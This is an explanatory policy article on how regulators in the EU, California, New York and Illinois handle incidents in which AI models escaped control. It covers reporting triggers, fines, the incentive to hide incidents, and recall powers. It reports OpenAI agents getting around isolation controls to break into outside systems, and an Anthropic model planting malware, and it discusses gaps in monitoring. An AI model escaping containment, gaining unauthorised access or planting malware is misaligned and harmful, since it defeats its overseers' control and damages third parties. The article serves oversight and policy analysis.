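The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. At first it relied on documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. It asked for more detail on the break-ins, including whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. On 9 October it also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models escaping control.

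Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the cases the first test of those rules. The main legal dispute is over an exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that it covers both companies' incidents because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption is also harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, than to the unreleased prototype.

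The companies may have another defence based on timing. Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the break-ins happened before the Commission could enforce those duties.

According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. More than four months after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and any order or fine would take longer. Under the rules reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a developer can see the case file and respond in writing to preliminary findings. These rights protect companies from mistaken penalties but slow the process.

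### Reporting deadlines

California, New York and Illinois use broadly the same four triggers for a report, which Illinois's law calls a "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

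The table combines Latham & Watkins' comparison of the state laws with the EU's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice.

| Place | What triggers a report | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (in force) | The four triggers above | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | Broadly the same | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
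| Illinois (from January 2027) | The four triggers above | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU (in force) | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, fundamental rights or critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

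If the Medicare breach had triggered these duties on 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August, the EU code's five-day deadline on 17 August and California's on 27 August. OpenAI reported on 10 September. Under the EU code, a developer files an initial report followed by fuller ones, so it does not have to finish its investigation before reporting.

However, the state laws require reports to state officials, not to the victim, so even a report made to California on time might not have reached Services Australia.

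### Incidents that the developer does not have to report

California's law was in force during both incidents. Neither is known to have killed or injured anyone, and only the law's trigger for deception could plausibly apply. OpenAI acknowledges that, in the Hugging Face case, its models got around controls meant to isolate them. It is a matter of judgement whether they did so by deception and whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law also excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

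The developer makes these judgements first, using evidence that perhaps only it has. If it decides an incident falls below the threshold, the state receives no report to review. California also keeps the reports it receives out of its public records, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI filed one. A year with no reports might mean there were no incidents, that developers missed them, or that developers interpreted the law narrowly.

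This leaves out many of the most useful warnings. Both of OpenAI's incidents revealed weak containment before anyone is known to have suffered serious harm. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that companies now decide what to disclose after such escapes, when and how, and that governments want this to change. Australia's review recommends considering mandatory reports, with fixed deadlines, for misaligned behaviour and for cyber incidents caused by agents.

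A better trigger would be an event that investigators can establish from logs, such as an agent gaining unauthorised access to any computer outside the company. The developer would have to report the event even if it considered the risk low. Trivial reports need not overwhelm regulators. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 minor reports a year would take an official 500 hours, or a little over a quarter of a full-time job. Regulators could then investigate only serious or repeated incidents.

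### Why developers miss incidents

A duty to report cannot help if nobody notices the incident. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described the practical obstacles in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* in March 2026, drawing on expert workshops and published research. One obstacle is that logs are scattered across the systems involved. In the payment company's case, the developer may hold the model's outputs, a cloud provider the server logs, and the bank the payment records. An investigator may need all three to find out why $600 left the account.

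NIST also reports that human review is hard to scale up as companies release systems quickly, and that methods for detecting deceptive behaviour are still immature. If a developer searched a billion agent runs with a program that wrongly flags one in 10,000, it would get 100,000 false alarms. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about nine people a year.

NIST found few trusted standards for monitoring and poorly developed ways to share information about incidents. For example, when OpenAI emailed Services Australia, it used an official address for reporting weaknesses, but neither side had an established way to flag that an AI agent had already exploited one.

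People can sometimes supply information missing from the logs. The EU's AI Office has opened a tool for whistleblowers, as Mätzler notes, and another for complaints from the public. A whistleblower inside the company could have told officials about the Medicare breach in August, when the victim still didn't know about it.

### When a fine is large enough to matter

A company with revenue of $17 billion in a 92-day quarter takes in about $128,000 a minute. Illinois's maximum fine of $3 million for a repeat violation therefore equals about 23 minutes of revenue. If a court treated five unreported incidents as five violations, the maximum would be $13 million, or less than two hours of revenue. At that pace, the company would take in $68 billion a year, and the EU could fine it up to $2.04 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. The EU bases this limit on the previous year's turnover, so it would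 be lower for a fast-growing company.

A company deciding whether to comply also has to consider how likely it is to pay a fine. If that probability is p and the fine is F, the expected penalty is p × F.

| Probability of paying the maximum fine | Expected penalty in Illinois | Expected penalty in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3 million | $2.04 billion |
| 10% | $300,000 | $204 million |
| 1% | $30,000 | $20.4 million |

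Suppose a legally required safeguard costs $20 million. A company that cared only about fines would never buy it to avoid the Illinois penalty, even if the state were certain to detect the violation. The EU's maximum fine would make the safeguard worthwhile if the company had about a 1% chance of having to pay it. But regulators seldom impose the maximum. If the Commission had a 20% chance of detecting the violation, proved half of the cases it detected and set fines at a tenth of the maximum, the expected penalty would also be 1% of the maximum, or $20.4 million.

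Companies also have to decide whether to report a violation that nobody else has noticed. Let B be the fine for the violation, H the extra fine for hiding it, and q the probability that outsiders discover it. Reporting costs B, while hiding costs q(B + H) on average. Reporting is cheaper only if

H > B(1 − q)/q.

If a hidden violation has a 10% chance of being discovered, the extra fine for hiding it must be more than nine times the fine for the violation itself to make hiding cost more, on average, than reporting. For a $1 million violation, that means more than $9 million, three times Illinois's maximum for a repeat violation. A regulator can reduce the extra fine needed by lowering the fine for companies that report promptly, or by raising the chance of discovery through inspections and whistleblowers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the first method, normally waiving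 penalties for pilots who report an accidental violation to a confidential system within ten days.

Companies have reasons besides fines to disclose incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents that outsiders might never have traced to them. The companies may have feared leaks and damage to their reputations, or thought it right to warn the victims. Developers must also answer the European Commission's formal questions or risk a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

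### Liability in court

Only the state attorney general can enforce Illinois's frontier AI law, so victims cannot sue under it, but they may have a claim under ordinary law. If an agent causes $50 million in damage and there is a 10% chance that the victims learn who was responsible and win, the developer's expected cost is $5 million, more than Illinois's maximum fine for a single violation. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a lawsuit connected with the Hugging Face case.

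Lawsuits can also uncover evidence. Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, notes that a person affected by a data breach might sue for serious invasion of privacy and use court procedures to learn more about it. But victims must first know that something happened, and damages depend on the harm they suffered. Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. Lawsuits therefore put little pressure on a developer whose agent reveals a dangerous weakness without doing much damage.

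Criminal law is also difficult to apply, because hacking offences usually require that a person intended to gain access, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended either break-in. The Australian review suggests an offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a model does harm and its developer had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Courts would then have to decide which steps were reasonable, and a developer's own safety case or test records could become evidence against it.

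### Who can stop a running system

The people closest to an agent can usually stop it fastest. The payment company can cancel the agent's access to the bank, which works even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop. The developer can cut off the model for every customer at once, and a cloud provider can shut down the servers. Regulators act more slowly and depend on these companies to carry out their orders. The three American state laws allow fines but do not let officials order a model shut down. In September, a European Commission spokesperson said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen.

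A hosted model is simple to recall because customers use it over the internet while the weights stay on servers the developer controls. The developer can switch it off or return everyone to an earlier version within hours. A recall may disrupt customers who rely on the model, so they need a fallback. The payment company, for example, would need people who could pay urgent invoices by hand. Shutting down a model does not repair damage it has already done. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model had planted malware, which would have remained after the model stopped running.

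Withdrawing a model from the market may not stop its developer from using it internally. The agent in the Medicare case was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, so a ban on sales alone would not have stopped it. An effective order would also have to cover internal use, for example by forbidding tests with an internet connection until the developer had fixed its containment.

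Downloadable weights are much harder to recall. The developer can remove its own copy and ask hosting sites to do the same, and regulators can act against companies that offer the model as a service. These steps don't delete copies on private computers. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 95% of them delete it when asked, 500 copies remain, and an attacker needs only one. Regulators therefore have to address the most serious dangers before the weights are released.

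### Repair orders for aircraft and recalls of medical devices

When the FAA finds a dangerous fault that may affect other aircraft of the same type, it can issue an airworthiness directive. The directive identifies the affected aircraft, specifies the repair or inspection, and sets a deadline. Nobody may legally fly an aircraft that does not comply. In January 2024, the day after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft of that model until airlines had inspected them.

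A regulator can act quickly and still order the wrong remedy. Nine days after the first fatal 737 MAX crash in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add pilot instructions to the flight manual but let the aircraft keep flying. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The second crash came in March 2019, before Boeing had corrected the software. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later and kept it out of service until November 2020, when it allowed the aircraft to return with revised software.

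Medical device recalls rely more on the manufacturer. American manufacturers must normally report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning about them, or within five working days if urgent action is needed. Most recalls are voluntary, but the FDA can order one if a device is likely to cause serious harm. A recall often means repairing a device or changing its instructions while patients keep using it.

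Manufacturers also have to reach the people who use the device. In June 2021 Philips recalled millions of breathing machines because users could inhale particles from foam inside them. Nine months later, the FDA ordered the company to do more to notify patients, after finding that many still did not know about the recall.

AI regulators could combine these methods. An order could name the affected versions of a model, specify a repair and give customers a deadline, or require an immediate shutdown if the danger is urgent. The developer of a hosted model could install many repairs itself, much faster than airlines can modify aircraft, but customers would have to fix their own tools and permissions. After an order about unapproved payments, for example, an inspector could try to send $600 through the payment company's system before the agent resumed operating.
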